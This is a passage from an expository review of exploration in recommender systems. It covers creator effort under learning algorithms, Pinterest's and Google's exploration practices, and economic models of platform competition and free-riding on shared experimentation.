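How a platform learns can also affect how much effort creators put into each item. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, model creators who compete for recommendations and publish something new in every round. The platform doesn't know the new items' quality, so it chooses a creator based on past work. A creator earns 1 for each recommendation and loses (effort)^c whether or not the platform recommends her. She discounts each later round by a factor β.

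Suppose the platform uses Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. It usually picks each creator with a probability proportional to

exp(η × total value of her past items to the user),

and picks at random a share γ of the time. The learning rate η determines how strongly past quality affects the next recommendation. Standard versions of the algorithm reduce η over time, roughly as 1/√t after t rounds, so that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

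But a low learning rate also weakens the reward for good work. If a creator makes an effort today, it raises her chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most (1 − γ) × η × effort. She will not pay more for that effort than the discounted recommendations are worth, so over a long horizon her effort can't exceed

[η × (1 − γ) × β / (1 − β)]^(1/(c − 1)).

If c is 2, β is 0.9 and γ is close to zero, this limit is 9η. With η equal to 1/√t, the limit falls from 0.9 after 100 rounds to 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million, and user welfare falls with it. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for EXP3, a version of the algorithm that gets user feedback only on the items it recommends.

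A low-regret algorithm can produce a poor catalogue. Regret compares the platform's choices with the best creator available, and in this model every creator eventually makes little effort. Random exploration does not help, because random recommendations do not reward quality. In the formula, a higher γ lowers the limit on effort.

Hu and colleagues propose that the platform stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a standard. With P creators, they set the standard just below (β/P)^(1/c), so that staying eligible is worth slightly more than the effort it takes. All creators then meet the standard in every round except the last. With ten creators and the same numbers as before, their effort stays at about 0.3 instead of shrinking towards zero. With 1,000 creators, it is only 0.03, because each gets a thousandth of the recommendations.

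A more elaborate version sets a separate standard for each creator, so one might serve cooks and another woodworkers. The guaranteed level of user welfare then no longer shrinks as the number of creators grows. In a limiting case with at least as many creators as types of user, this guaranteed level equals the best any algorithm could achieve.

These algorithms need to know the quality of every new item, even those the platform never showed. Hu and colleagues leave open how to adapt them to a platform that sees only reactions to its own recommendations. If those reactions are noisy, permanently excluding creators would also punish good ones for a single video that got poor reactions by chance, much as a greedy algorithm drops good items after a poor start. The model also assumes that creators plan all their work at the beginning and that the platform can't judge an item before showing it.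 Hu and colleagues don't expect real platforms to use these exact algorithms, but they think a platform that reacts slowly to quality will weaken creators' incentives in practice too.

### Long-run measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest has built long-term measurement into its routine testing. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain why the company decided against splitting its catalogue. Dividing its separate collections of images, videos and products would be expensive, give users in each test a worse service, and limit how many tests could run at once.

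Pinterest keeps a group of users who see only content that existed before the experiment began. Everyone else also gets new content, but the company randomly hides an equal amount of content for the comparison so that the two catalogues are the same size. The difference in successful sessions, as Pinterest defines them, measures what fresh content adds.

This difference was 24% larger in North America in 2025 than in 2024, and 49% larger elsewhere. Fresh content increased the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5% in 2025, about five times its effect on other sessions in North America. These figures show that new content is valuable, but they don't isolate the effect of exploration, because some of that content would have found an audience without it. The growth from 2024 to 2025 may also reflect changes in what people uploaded.

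For everyday decisions, Pinterest uses a quicker measure, the number of positive reactions to content it hasn't yet shown enough to judge. More of these reactions mean that more items gain an established audience. Engineers can count them in an ordinary A/B test, so a change that helps new items can show a benefit within the test period. But each launch also had to stay within a strict limit on lost overall engagement, so an immediate loss could still block a change that would have helped later.

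Pinterest explores partly by adding a bonus to the score of little-seen items,

α / √(1 + β × number of views),

where α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks. If β is 0.01, the bonus falls to 71% of its initial value after 100 views and 30% after 1,000. On pages of related content, this rule increased reactions to under-explored items by 3.1%. A neural linear bandit that used an upper confidence bound added another 5.3%.

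Ranking models are biased against new items because they rely heavily on past reaction counts, which new items lack. To correct this, Pinterest's engineers randomly hid these counts during training, so that the model learned to judge items by their content, and they improved the descriptions of that content. Such changes to the model increased reactions to under-explored items by 18.5%, more than the 16.9% added by a separate pool of promising new items, which was similar in purpose to reserved slots. Better predictions also reduce the need for deliberate exploration and the immediate loss that comes with it.

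The number of content providers whose share of engagement passed a set threshold rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025. This is a comparison over time, not a randomized test, so the new system may not have caused all of the increase.

### Exploring more selectively

Other companies have also tried to make each trial more useful. Wang and colleagues at Google built a filter that withholds new videos from viewers who are a poor match for them. The filter reduced exploration views by 20%. In a test that split both users and videos, it still increased the number of videos the system could recommend by 10%, and viewers were more satisfied with the new videos they saw.

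A platform may also explore too much because its initial estimates for new items are too high. Zhao (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, notes that Thompson sampling often starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, which gives a new item an expected rate of 50%. If the typical rate is 2%, an item with no successes in ten trials still has an estimated rate of 8%, so the algorithm keeps showing weak items. In a live test at the gaming company Roblox, more realistic initial estimates reduced wasted views and increased the share of displays that led to play.

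*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes another way to approximate Thompson sampling, using a small network to represent the ranking model's uncertainty. In the paper's live test, new videos got more views, as well as more likes and completed views per showing.

### Language models and generative recommenders

Google now also uses language models to suggest interests that a viewer's own history doesn't show. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used on a short-video platform with billions of users. A language model takes two of a viewer's interests and suggests a new one, and a conventional recommender then chooses videos on that topic. Google computes the suggestions in advance because running the model for each request would cost too much.

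The language model can draw on general knowledge, not just on what the platform has already shown. But its training can restore the feedback loop. When the engineers considered training it on more of the platform's viewing histories, they found that it already repeated its training examples about 40% of the time. They also tried training it directly to maximize positive reactions, but it soon produced suggestions in the wrong format 98% of the time and kept proposing popular words such as "cat" and "toys".

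They solved this by using one model to generate many suggestions and another to pick those that similar viewers had liked. In live tests, the combined system showed a higher share of unfamiliar topics than the platform's other recommenders, including a neural linear bandit. Viewers also responded more positively to its videos than to those from recommenders designed purely for exploitation. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports that, in live tests lasting over 30 days, a model that also analyses the videos produced a similar gain in novelty.

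The overall effect on engagement can still be tiny. In a test of more than 30 days, a Google system that writes descriptions of each viewer's current and possible new interests increased watch time by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, point out that even these increases amount to a lot of viewing on a platform with billions of users.

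Videos chosen for possible new interests got 41% fewer views in the feed than those chosen for known interests, but viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The researchers conclude that the ranking model holds back novel content that viewers would like. The figures are consistent with that but don't prove it, because the model may let through only the most promising novel videos, which would do well even if the rejected ones would have done badly. The company could test this by showing a random sample of the rejected videos.

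Some companies are also replacing their recommenders with generative models, which produce recommendations from a user's sequence of past actions much as a language model predicts text. Recommenders built this way still need to explore. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write in *Don't Waste It* (2026) that companies still usually add novelty and diversity after the model has made its predictions. They propose building these goals into training, and report better results on three datasets. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) notes that researchers rarely make new users or items the main test of such models, so it remains unclear how well the models handle them.

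*Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day live test of a new training method on the wholesale site 1688. The method increased how often users saw and clicked on rarely shown products, and raised the total value of sales by 3.4% over an existing generative recommender. This shows that wider exposure need not reduce sales immediately, but the test was too short to show how sellers would respond.

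Short tests remain common even for systems designed to explore. The online retailer JD tested one for seven days on its home page, according to *DEGR* (2026). The full system raised a click-through measure by 1.22%, while a version without the constraint that made exploration more diverse raised it by 0.72%.

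## Competition for users

A platform may measure the long-term effects of exploration correctly and still avoid it, because users can leave before the benefits appear. The platform then loses the revenue and data those users would have provided. Competition can therefore make a patient company behave as if only the next recommendation mattered.

### Why the greedy platform wins

Aridor and colleagues model two platforms with the same items and the same initial beliefs about them. Before the first user arrives, each platform commits to a learning algorithm. Users then arrive one at a time, and each visits once. She picks a platform, which shows her an item and sees whether she likes it. The other platform learns nothing from her visit. Each platform aims to attract as many users as possible over the whole period, and it values late users as much as early ones. The theory dates from 2017, and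 the full paper, which adds simulations, appeared in a journal in 2025.

In the theory, users know both algorithms and how many users came before them, but not which platform those users chose or how they reacted. Suppose every user picks the platform where she expects to do better. In the earlier example, viewers finish a cooking clip 40% of the time, and a new woodworking clip has an expected finish rate of 31%. Platform A is greedy and shows the cooking clip. Platform B plans to test the woodworking clip on its first 100 viewers. If 10,000 more viewers followed, the benefit of this test would be many times the loss from running it.

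The first viewer compares 40% with 31% and chooses A. The second viewer can work out that B has had no viewers and would still show her the woodworking clip, so she chooses A too. Every later viewer reasons the same way, so B never runs its test.

Postponing the test doesn't help B. Suppose B shows the cooking clip to its first nine viewers and starts testing with its tenth. The first nine people to arrive see no difference between the platforms and choose at random. The tenth person to arrive knows there is a 1 in 512 chance that all nine went to B, in which case B would experiment on her. This makes B look worse by about 0.02 percentage points, so she chooses A. Later viewers also choose A, because A's greedy algorithm does no worse on average as it gets more data, while B gets no new data with which to improve.

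Aridor and colleagues prove that being greedy is a dominant strategy in this market, meaning that no other algorithm attracts more users, whatever the rival does. In the only equilibrium, both platforms are greedy. The result still holds if platforms discount the future at any rate. The short-sightedness comes entirely from the users, who gain nothing from a test that helps later visitors.

The theorem relies on users responding to tiny differences. It is also very sensitive to what they do when the platforms look equally good. If they always choose A in that case, A doesn't need to learn. It can show everyone the item that looked best at the start, and B will never get any users.

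### Users who sometimes choose the other platform

Real users do not always choose the platform that looks better. Suppose 10% of them choose between two platforms at random, perhaps because they don't know which is better. Each platform then gets at least 5% of users, however bad it looks, and a platform that explores can learn from them. If its algorithm is sufficiently better than its rival's, it eventually attracts everyone who compares the two.

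"Sufficiently better" is demanding because the exploring platform has to catch up while it serves few users. With 10% of users choosing at random, the proof requires its expected loss per user after n/40 users to be less than half its rival's after n users. The loss per user falls roughly as 1/√n for Thompson sampling and as 1/n^(1/3) for a well-tuned epsilon-greedy algorithm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Thompson sampling would meet the condition against an epsilon-greedy rival only after about 4 million users.

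The platform that learns faster can also lose. Aridor and colleagues show that any exploring algorithm loses to a copy of itself that sometimes makes a greedy choice and throws away the resulting data. The copy learns less from each user, but each user expects to do slightly better with it, so it attracts 95% of them. With that many users, it could make greedy choices up to 94% of the time and still win. Over a long enough period, Thompson sampling can beat a greedy algorithm that learns poorly, but a slightly greedier version of Thompson sampling can then beat the original. There may therefore be no pair of algorithms from which neither platform would gain by switching.

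Users may also respond gradually, so a platform that looks slightly worse gets slightly less than half of them. A platform that explores then loses only a few users at a time, and a much smaller advantage in learning is enough for it to overtake its rival. The gain from overtaking is also smaller, because each platform's share of new users approaches one half as both get closer to finding the best item.

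### Simulated markets

In the simulations, users know nothing about the platforms' algorithms. Each user chooses the platform with the higher reputation, which is the average reward of its last 100 users. Each platform has ten items and uses a greedy algorithm, epsilon-greedy with ε at 5%, or Thompson sampling. Each platform first serves some warm-up users who have no choice of platform, and then 2,000 users choose between the two.

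Aridor and colleagues ran each contest 1,000 times on each of three kinds of problem:

- **Needle in a haystack:** one item has a success rate of 70% and the other nine have 50%.
- **Uniform:** success rates are spread evenly between 25% and 75%.
- **Heavy tail:** many items are very good or very bad.

The table shows the percentage of users who chose a platform with Thompson sampling over a greedy one.

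| Problem | 20 warm-up users | 250 warm-up users | 500 warm-up users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 68 | 62 | 65 |
| Uniform | 44 | 52 | 58 |
| Heavy tail | 31 | 72 | 75 |

After a short warm-up, the greedy platform wins on two of the three problems. The contest often ends almost at once. On heavy-tail problems with 20 warm-up users, all 2,000 users chose the same platform in at least half of the runs, and on average the last switch came after 68 users. A platform that falls behind gets fewer users, learns less from them and falls further behind, which the researchers call a death spiral. With a longer warm-up, Thompson sampling can make most of its early mistakes before anyone compares the platforms.

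Thompson sampling wins on needle-in-a-haystack problems from the start. The researchers suggest that it finds the best item faster there, and that testing the others does little harm because none of them is very bad. The greedy algorithm also starts with less information than in the theorem, where it is given the distribution of success rates. In the simulations, every algorithm starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

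An algorithm's average performance doesn't reliably predict how many users it will win. On needle-in-a-haystack problems, a greedy platform tends either to find the best item and do slightly better than Thompson sampling, or to get stuck and do much worse. Users respond to which platform is ahead, not to the size of its lead. An algorithm that is often slightly ahead and occasionally far behind can therefore attract more users than one with a better average. On heavy-tail problems, for example, the greedy platform won 56% of users when competing with epsilon-greedy, even after 500 warm-up users.

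When 10% of users choose between platforms at random, Thompson sampling gains users from a greedy rival, but slowly. On heavy-tail problems, its share is 43% over 2,000 users, 66% over 5,000 and 76% over 10,000. Without random users, it stays at about 30%. On uniform problems with random users, its share is still only 48% over 5,000 users.

### What a head start is worth

One platform often enters a market before the others. Aridor and colleagues find that an incumbent with a long enough head start does best with Thompson sampling, because it can make its mistakes before users have an alternative. The entrant has no such period. On heavy-tail problems where the incumbent uses Thompson sampling and has a head start of 200 users, a greedy entrant wins 12% of users, while an entrant that also uses Thompson sampling wins 0.3%.

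The head start gives the incumbent both data and a reputation. To separate these advantages, the researchers reran the contest twice, once with the incumbent's algorithm reset to its state before the head start and once with users ignoring the reputation the incumbent had built up.

| Incumbent's advantage | Greedy entrant's share of users |
|---|---|
| None (both start together) | 69% |
| Reputation only | 34% |
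| Data only | 15% |
| Both | 12% |

Data was therefore the larger advantage for an incumbent that explored well. For a greedy incumbent, the two advantages were about equal, because a greedy algorithm collects less useful data from the same number of users.

Giving the incumbent a 50-user head start cut the greedy entrant's share from 69% to 39%. Aridor and colleagues explain that when companies compete, a small lead in data attracts users, who supply more data and widen the lead. They say this effect is overlooked by economists who argue that data gives incumbents little protection because each extra observation adds less than the one before. That argument, they say, considers a company's learning in isolation from competition.

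The mechanism is plausible, but the simulations can't show how large the advantage is for a real company. Fifty extra users matter a great deal in them because each platform is learning about only ten items. The simulated users also all see the same scores and move together to whichever platform is ahead.

The head start was good for users. When an incumbent used Thompson sampling and a greedy platform entered later, users did almost as well as with a monopolist using Thompson sampling. When two greedy platforms started together, users did about as well as with a greedy monopolist. Adding more greedy platforms left users no better off and sometimes slightly worse off, even though one might expect it to improve the chance that at least one platform finds the best item. A regulator who made entry easier in such a market might therefore reduce both the incumbent's power and its exploration.

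### Too little competition and too much

Many economists since Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 book have argued that companies innovate most when competition is moderate, so that a graph of innovation against competition looks like an upside-down U. Aridor and colleagues interpret their results this way, counting the adoption of a better exploration algorithm as innovation. Exploring is too dangerous for a platform if users always choose the one that looks better, and a better algorithm attracts no additional users if they choose without regard to quality. Between these extremes, a platform can survive a period of learning and win users afterwards.

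In earlier models with this pattern, companies weigh the cost of research against the profit it brings. Here, a platform can lose users by adopting a better algorithm, even one that costs nothing, because the algorithm damages the platform's reputation in the short run.

The low-competition side of the curve depends on what a monopolist wants. Aridor and colleagues assume that a monopolist gets the same users whatever it does, and so picks the algorithm that is cheapest to run. They acknowledge that a monopolist whose profit rises with users' satisfaction would choose the best algorithm. Users would then do better than under competition, because competition divides the data between two platforms. A feed that earns more when people watch more is closer to this second case, to the extent that people watch what they value.

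### One user who keeps coming back

Competition has a very different effect in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (*Management Science*, 2024). Cao and colleagues extend their monopoly model, with its mass-market and niche content, to two platforms and one user who can switch freely between them at any moment. Each platform has its own two types of niche content. The user doesn't know which type she prefers, and both she and the platform learn this from her reactions to the content. While she is on one platform, the other earns nothing and learns nothing about her taste.

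Each platform again shows niche content until its belief about the user's taste falls to a cutoff. In equilibrium, the formula for this cutoff is the same as for a monopoly, except that the user's discount rate replaces the firm's. Suppose again that the user likes her preferred niche type with probability α = 0.8 and mass-market content with probability c = 0.7, so that the myopic cutoff is 0.833. If her discount rate is 3, γ in the formula is √(1 + 8 × 3 × 0.444), or 3.42, and the cutoff is

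0.833 × 2.42 / (4.42 − 1.67) = 0.73.

A monopolist with a discount rate of 0.6 would keep testing until its belief fell to 58%. A platform with a rival stops at 73%, whatever its discount rate.

The platform can do no better than follow her preferences. If its belief is below 73%, she prefers mass-market content to another woodworking clip. Showing her woodworking anyway would lose her to the rival, so the platform would neither earn from her nor get the information that made the test worthwhile. If its belief is just above 73%, she still wants woodworking and likes it about 64% of the time. The platform could switch early to mass-market content, but the rival also has it, so the platform would get at best half of her time at a rate of 70%, worth 35%.

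Cao and colleagues prove that this equilibrium gives the user the highest utility she could get from the content on both platforms, judged by her own discount rate. She may still not end up with her favourite. Suppose a platform is initially 88% sure that each of many such users prefers woodworking, and its rival offers only mass-market content. With the 73% cutoff, the platform wrongly stops showing woodworking to 33% of all users, compared with 17% under the patient monopolist. These users accept the higher risk because they care so much about the next few clips.

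Competition can also increase exploration. If the platform's discount rate is 2 and the user's is 0.3, a monopolist would give up on niche content at 71%, while a competing platform would never give up. The usual prediction that competition reduces exploration therefore depends on users being less patient than platforms.

Cao and colleagues think users are impatient. They cite a study in which a tenth-of-a-second delay in loading a shopping page cut the share of visitors who bought something by 7%. The study shows that people dislike waiting, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up now for better recommendations next month. The model also assumes that users understand that an odd recommendation today may improve tomorrow's. A user who doesn't understand this will leave sooner, as if she were less patient. The researchers therefore suggest that teaching people how their reactions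 shape a feed could benefit both users and competing platforms.

### An upgrade that leaves both platforms worse off

In that equilibrium, both platforms already have forward-looking algorithms. Cao and colleagues also ask whether platforms with myopic algorithms would pay a fixed cost K to upgrade. They simulate a market in which α is 0.75, c is 0.6 and both platforms start with a belief of 70%. The table gives one platform's average profit when the user's discount rate is 3.

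| This platform's choice | Rival stays myopic | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Stays myopic | 2.99 | 1.34 |
| Upgrades | 5.38 − K | 3.53 − K |

Upgrading raises a platform's profit by about 2.4 before costs if its rival stays myopic, and by 2.2 if its rival upgrades. Both therefore upgrade whenever the cost K is below 2.2. But when both upgrade, each earns only about 0.5 more before costs than if neither had. If K is between 0.5 and 2.2, the platforms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by upgrading whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither upgraded. They can therefore earn more when the technology is more expensive. If K is 2, both upgrade and earn 1.53 each, whereas if K is 2.5, neither upgrades and they earn 2.99 each.

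This happens because a platform that upgrades takes much of its gain from its rival. The first to upgrade gains 2.4, of which nearly 1.7 is the other platform's loss and the remaining 0.7 comes from better recommendations. The user benefits when both upgrade, since the forward-looking equilibrium gives her the best result available.

Competition can thus strengthen the incentive to build a forward-looking algorithm, even if it makes that algorithm explore less. A monopolist in the same position would gain at most 1.5 from the upgrade, because it has no rival to take users from and even perfect knowledge of the user's taste would only raise the share of recommendations she likes from 60% to 75%.

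The incentive weakens as the user becomes less patient, because the two algorithms then recommend more similar content. The highest cost at which both platforms upgrade falls from 2.6 when her discount rate is 1 to 0.8 when it is 1,000, and it approaches zero as the rate rises further. When the user is sufficiently impatient, a monopolist therefore has more reason to upgrade than a competing platform does, as Cao and colleagues emphasize. She would not welcome the upgrade, because a patient monopolist would then test her tastes far more than she wants.

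### Rivals who copy each other

Rivals may explore less not only because users can leave, but also because a company that tests something new may reveal what it has learned through its later choices. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) studies this problem in a model without users. Two players, Alice and Bob, repeatedly choose between a safe arm and a risky one. Each sees which arm the other chose, but not the reward. Each wants to maximize their own total reward minus the other's, much like companies in a saturated market where one can grow only at the other's expense.

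Suppose Alice tries the risky arm first. Bob can stay with the safe arm for that round and the next, then copy each of her choices one round later. If she continues with the risky arm, it is probably good, so he switches to it, and if she returns to the safe arm, he uses that too. Bob avoids the possible loss from the first test and uses what Alice learned only one round after she does.

Both players therefore explore less than someone playing alone. Let m be the risky arm's expected reward, g its Gittins index and β the discount factor. Brânzei and Peres prove that rivals never try it if the safe reward is above

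(βm + g) / (1 + β),

which lies between m and g. For example, suppose every success rate is equally likely for a new item and β is 0.9. The Gittins index is then about 0.70, so a lone player tries the new item if the known one succeeds less than 70% of the time. Rivals leave it untried if the known item succeeds more than 61% of the time.

Rivals are not completely myopic, though. A myopic player would try the new item only if the known one succeeded less than 50% of the time, while rivals in this example always try it below about 54%. Alice still gains something from what she learns, because Bob sees her choices but not her results. If he could see both, exploring would give her no informational advantage, and the best strategy would be to choose the item with the higher expected reward. If the two instead maximized their combined reward, they would explore more than a lone player, since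 a discovery would benefit both.

### Who benefits from the information later

Aridor and colleagues find that competition can leave users with poor recommendations, while Cao and colleagues find that it gives the user the best result available to her. In both models, competition forces platforms to serve the interests of the user who is choosing now. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether that user will be there to benefit from what the platform learns.

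In the first model, she visits once, so a test can only make her visit worse, and all the benefit goes to people who come later and have no say in her choice. In the second, she returns, and she will tolerate a few clips she may not like because the platform will use her reactions to choose better ones for her. If her discount rate rises without limit, she stops caring about later recommendations, and the platforms' cutoff rises to the myopic 83%. Platforms then face the same incentives as they do with a stream of one-time visitors.

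The two papers also measure welfare differently. Aridor and colleagues add up the rewards of everyone who visits either platform, so a test that slightly harms one user but helps thousands counts as a gain. Cao and colleagues model a single user and leave out any learning that could help others. Their platforms serve that user perfectly, but the model includes no other users who could be neglected.

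Most real feeds combine the two situations. Testing a regular user's tastes mainly benefits that user, as in the model with one user, while testing a new item mainly benefits other users, as in the model with one-time visitors. Competition should therefore discourage testing new items more than testing a regular user's tastes.

This pressure is probably strongest on new platforms. Regular users of an established platform also benefit from what it has already learned from other people, so a platform that has explored for years may look better than a greedy rival even while it keeps testing new items. The simulations with long warm-ups also suggest this. Neither model covers mature platforms whose content keeps changing, a case Aridor and colleagues leave for future work.

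Differences between users could also reduce competition. In both models, the platforms compete for the same people with the same general kind of content. If some viewers wanted crafts and others wanted sport, a small platform might learn to serve one group well instead of competing with a larger rival for all of them. Mansour, Slivkins and Wu raised this possibility in 2017, in the first version of the theory, but did not model it.

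### Evidence from real markets

There is little evidence on how competition affects exploration by real recommender systems. Aridor and colleagues and Cao and colleagues offer proofs and simulations, and Brânzei and Peres offer proofs, but none tests a prediction on field data. Google and Pinterest both explore on purpose while competing for people's time, which suggests that users don't leave a platform over tiny differences in quality. Their exploration doesn't show whether these companies would explore more or less without rivals.

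In *Competition and ambidexterity*, Raffaele Morandi Stagni, Juan Santaló Mediavilla and a co-author propose that companies facing a new competitive threat shift towards exploitation for a time, because failure suddenly seems close, and later return to exploration. They test this on US manufacturers' search for new technology. The parallel with recommender systems is distant, since that search is slower and more deliberate than choosing the next video. If platforms behaved the same way, a study of the first months after a rival's arrival would overstate the lasting effect of competition on exploration.

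Cao and colleagues make the testable prediction that, if users are less patient than companies, a platform will recommend more mainstream content after a strong competitor enters its market, as Instagram and YouTube did when they began to compete with TikTok in short videos. They also expect more mainstream recommendations in music streaming, where competition is strong, than on YouTube. Simply comparing the two would prove little, because songs and videos differ in many other ways. Even a before-and-after study of TikTok would have to separate the recommender's response from changes in who used the app and what creators posted.

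## Pooled data and free-riding

When users learn from one another's trials, each would rather someone else tried the uncertain item. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's exploration while exploring less oneself. Free-riding can make a group explore too little even if every member is patient and no platform fears losing users to a rival.

### Several people facing the same choice

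In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extended the model of one risky and one safe arm to several players. The risky arm is either good for all players or bad for all players, and each player learns from the others' trials as well as her own. Information is therefore a public good, which a player can use without trying the risky arm herself.

Suppose ten listeners with identical tastes each hear one podcast episode a day. Each episode comes from one of the two shows in the earlier example, either the established show, which has a 60% finish rate, or the new one, which is equally likely to have a rate of 90% or 20%. Suppose also that the listeners need a combined 60 trials of the new show to find out which rate it has, and that they learn nothing before then.

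Each listener finishes an average of 0.15 fewer episodes a day because she doesn't know whether the new show is good. If she knew, she would finish 75% of episodes on average (90% if the show is good and 60% if it isn't), compared with 60% now. While trying the new show, she finishes another 0.05 fewer episodes a day, because on average she finishes only 55% of its episodes.

Suppose the other nine try the new show every day. If the tenth listener joins them, the group completes its 60 trials in 6 days, and she loses 6 × 0.20 = 1.2 finished episodes. If she stays with the established show, the trials take 6.7 days, but she loses only 0.15 a day, or 1.0 in total. She therefore does better by leaving the trials to the others, and each of them could reason the same way.

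But if they all left the trials to someone else, nobody would learn anything. When the others make three trials a day between them, a listener is indifferent, because she loses 3.0 episodes whether she stays out (20 days at 0.15) or joins in (15 days at 0.20). In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each listener tries the new show a third of the time, so the other nine together make three trials a day.

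| | Trials per day | Days needed | Finished episodes lost per listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listener alone | 1 | 60 | 12 |
| Ten, each choosing for herself | 3.3 | 18 | 3.0 |
| Ten, acting as a group | 10 | 6 | 1.2 |

Keller and Rady (2019), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, prove a general formula for N players who do not discount the future. Let s be the safe arm's reward, m the risky arm's expected reward, and f the reward a player would expect if she knew the truth. Apart from a correction for any free information from outside the group, each player spends a share

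I / (N − 1), where I = (f − s) / (s − m),

of her time on the risky arm, or all of it if the formula gives more than 1. In the example, I is 0.15/0.05, or 3.

In this example, each listener after the fourth brings no benefit to the rest, because the others cut back their own trials in response. With 100 listeners, each tries the new show only 3% of the time, so the trials take nearly 20 days instead of 18, and each listener still loses 3.0 episodes. If the 100 acted as a group, they would finish in less than a day and lose 0.12 episodes each.

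Bolton and Harris also consider impatient players, who, unlike patient ones, care how soon information arrives. They find a second effect that works against free-riding, which economists call the encouragement effect. If a listener's early trials go well, the others become more optimistic and start trying the show themselves, which brings her more information sooner. This gives her a reason to explore now, and she may continue after a lone listener would have given up. The effect reduces free-riding but doesn't eliminate it, so the players still do worse than they would if they acted as a group.

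### When one success settles the matter

In the podcast example, free-riding only delays the discovery. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) show in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* that it can also make a group permanently abandon a good option. One of their examples is a new drug that is either very effective or little better than a placebo. Health authorities in different places decide how many patients should get it, and see one another's results. In the model, a bad drug never works, so the first success anywhere proves that the drug is good. Until then, everyone slowly becomes more pessimistic.

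Let g be the average reward from a good risky arm, r the discount rate, and λ the rate at which one player has successes with a good arm. With μ = r/λ, a group of N players that maximizes its combined reward stops exploring when its belief falls to

μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs].

Suppose s is half of g and r equals λ. A myopic player stops at 50%, a patient player on her own at 33%, and a group of ten at 8%. The group continues longest because a success would benefit all ten people.

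If the ten players each act in their own interest and all behave alike, they stop exploring when their belief that the arm is good falls to 33%, as a single player would. Keller and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of players, so ten explore no more in total than one would. If the initial belief is 50%, they abandon a good arm half the time, whereas ten players acting as a group would abandon it 9% of the time.

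The encouragement effect disappears in this model because a player can make the others more optimistic only by having a success, and after that she has nothing left to learn from them. At a belief of 33%, the player who makes one more trial gains exactly as much as she gives up. The other nine would benefit too, but she doesn't take that into account.

Players can do somewhat better by taking turns exploring. If they swap roles a limited number of times, someone must be the last to explore, and she has no reason to continue below 33%. Keller and colleagues show that if the players keep swapping after smaller and smaller changes in belief, nobody is ever last and the total amount of exploration can come close to the ideal, although they still explore too slowly.

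In these equilibria, players respond only to the current belief. Later theorists have shown that players can sometimes eliminate free-riding if they also respond to one another's past behaviour, for example by giving up exploration when someone shirks.

Free-riding players still gain from one another's data. In the podcast example, each of the ten listeners loses 3.0 episodes, while she would lose 12 on her own. In Brânzei and Peres's model, even players who see only each other's choices can do better than they would alone, if they are not trying to beat each other.

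### Two platforms and many patient users

A recommender platform's algorithm normally sets how much its users explore, but users who can choose between platforms can pick the one that explores less. Jagadeesan and colleagues use this idea to connect free-riding with competition.

In their model, two platforms each commit to a learning algorithm. N users with identical tastes then simultaneously choose a platform and stay with it permanently. In every round, each user gets one recommendation, and her platform learns from the reactions of all its users. Users want the highest total reward over time, possibly discounted, and platforms want as many users as possible. The users' choices can often have more than one equilibrium, so each platform judges an algorithm by the smallest number of users it would get in any of them.

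Let R_A(n) be the total reward a user can expect from algorithm A when n users supply its data. The user quality level is the reward that users get once the platforms have chosen their algorithms and no user wants to change her choice. If users could end up with different rewards, it is the lowest of them. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare it with two benchmarks:

- **The best for a lone user:** the highest possible value of R_A(1), which a user would get from the best algorithm if she were its only source of data.
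- **The best for all users together:** the highest possible value of R_A(N), which each user would get if everyone used one platform with the best algorithm for the group.

The gap between these benchmarks measures what a user can gain from other people's data. Suppose an algorithm's total regret after M recommendations is roughly √M, the best worst-case rate. A lone user who gets T recommendations loses √T. If N users get T recommendations each, the algorithm makes N × T recommendations, and its total regret is √(NT). Each user's share of this is

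√(NT) / N = √(T/N).

Ignoring constants, a user who gets 10,000 recommendations loses 100 units of reward if she is alone and 10 if she is one of 100 users. To halve her loss, the platform needs four times as many users. (Jagadeesan and colleagues' informal discussion gives √(NT) as the loss of each user. This is probably a misprint, because it is the loss of all users combined and would mean that each does worse as others join.)

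The formula underestimates the loss when a platform has a huge number of users and only a few rounds. Everyone gets a first recommendation before the platform has learned from anyone, so other users' data can't reduce the loss from that round.

For the same reason, the two benchmarks are equal if users care only about the first recommendation. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that this reconciles their results with those of Aridor and colleagues, who model greedy platforms that give each one-time visitor the best recommendation available.

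### One user gets the best algorithm

When two platforms compete for a single user, she gets the reward of the algorithm that is best for her in any equilibrium. If neither platform offered that algorithm, at least one of them couldn't be sure of attracting her, and it could make sure by switching to that algorithm. So at least one platform must offer the best algorithm in equilibrium.

This is true whether or not the platforms share data. Economists have a similar result for prices, in which two companies selling the same product are enough to give buyers the full benefit of competition. The finding about platforms also agrees with the result of Cao and colleagues, who model a single user who can switch platforms at any moment.

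### Separate data can lock users in

The result changes when there are many users and each platform does not share its data. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that an algorithm serves each user better when more people use it. All users then end up on the same platform.

To see why, suppose that some users are on platform A, others are on platform B, and nobody wants to move. If someone on A moved to B, her data would improve B's recommendations, so she would do better than B's users do now. Since she prefers to stay, A's users must already be better off than B's. But the same argument, starting with someone on B, shows that B's users must be better off than A's, which is a contradiction.

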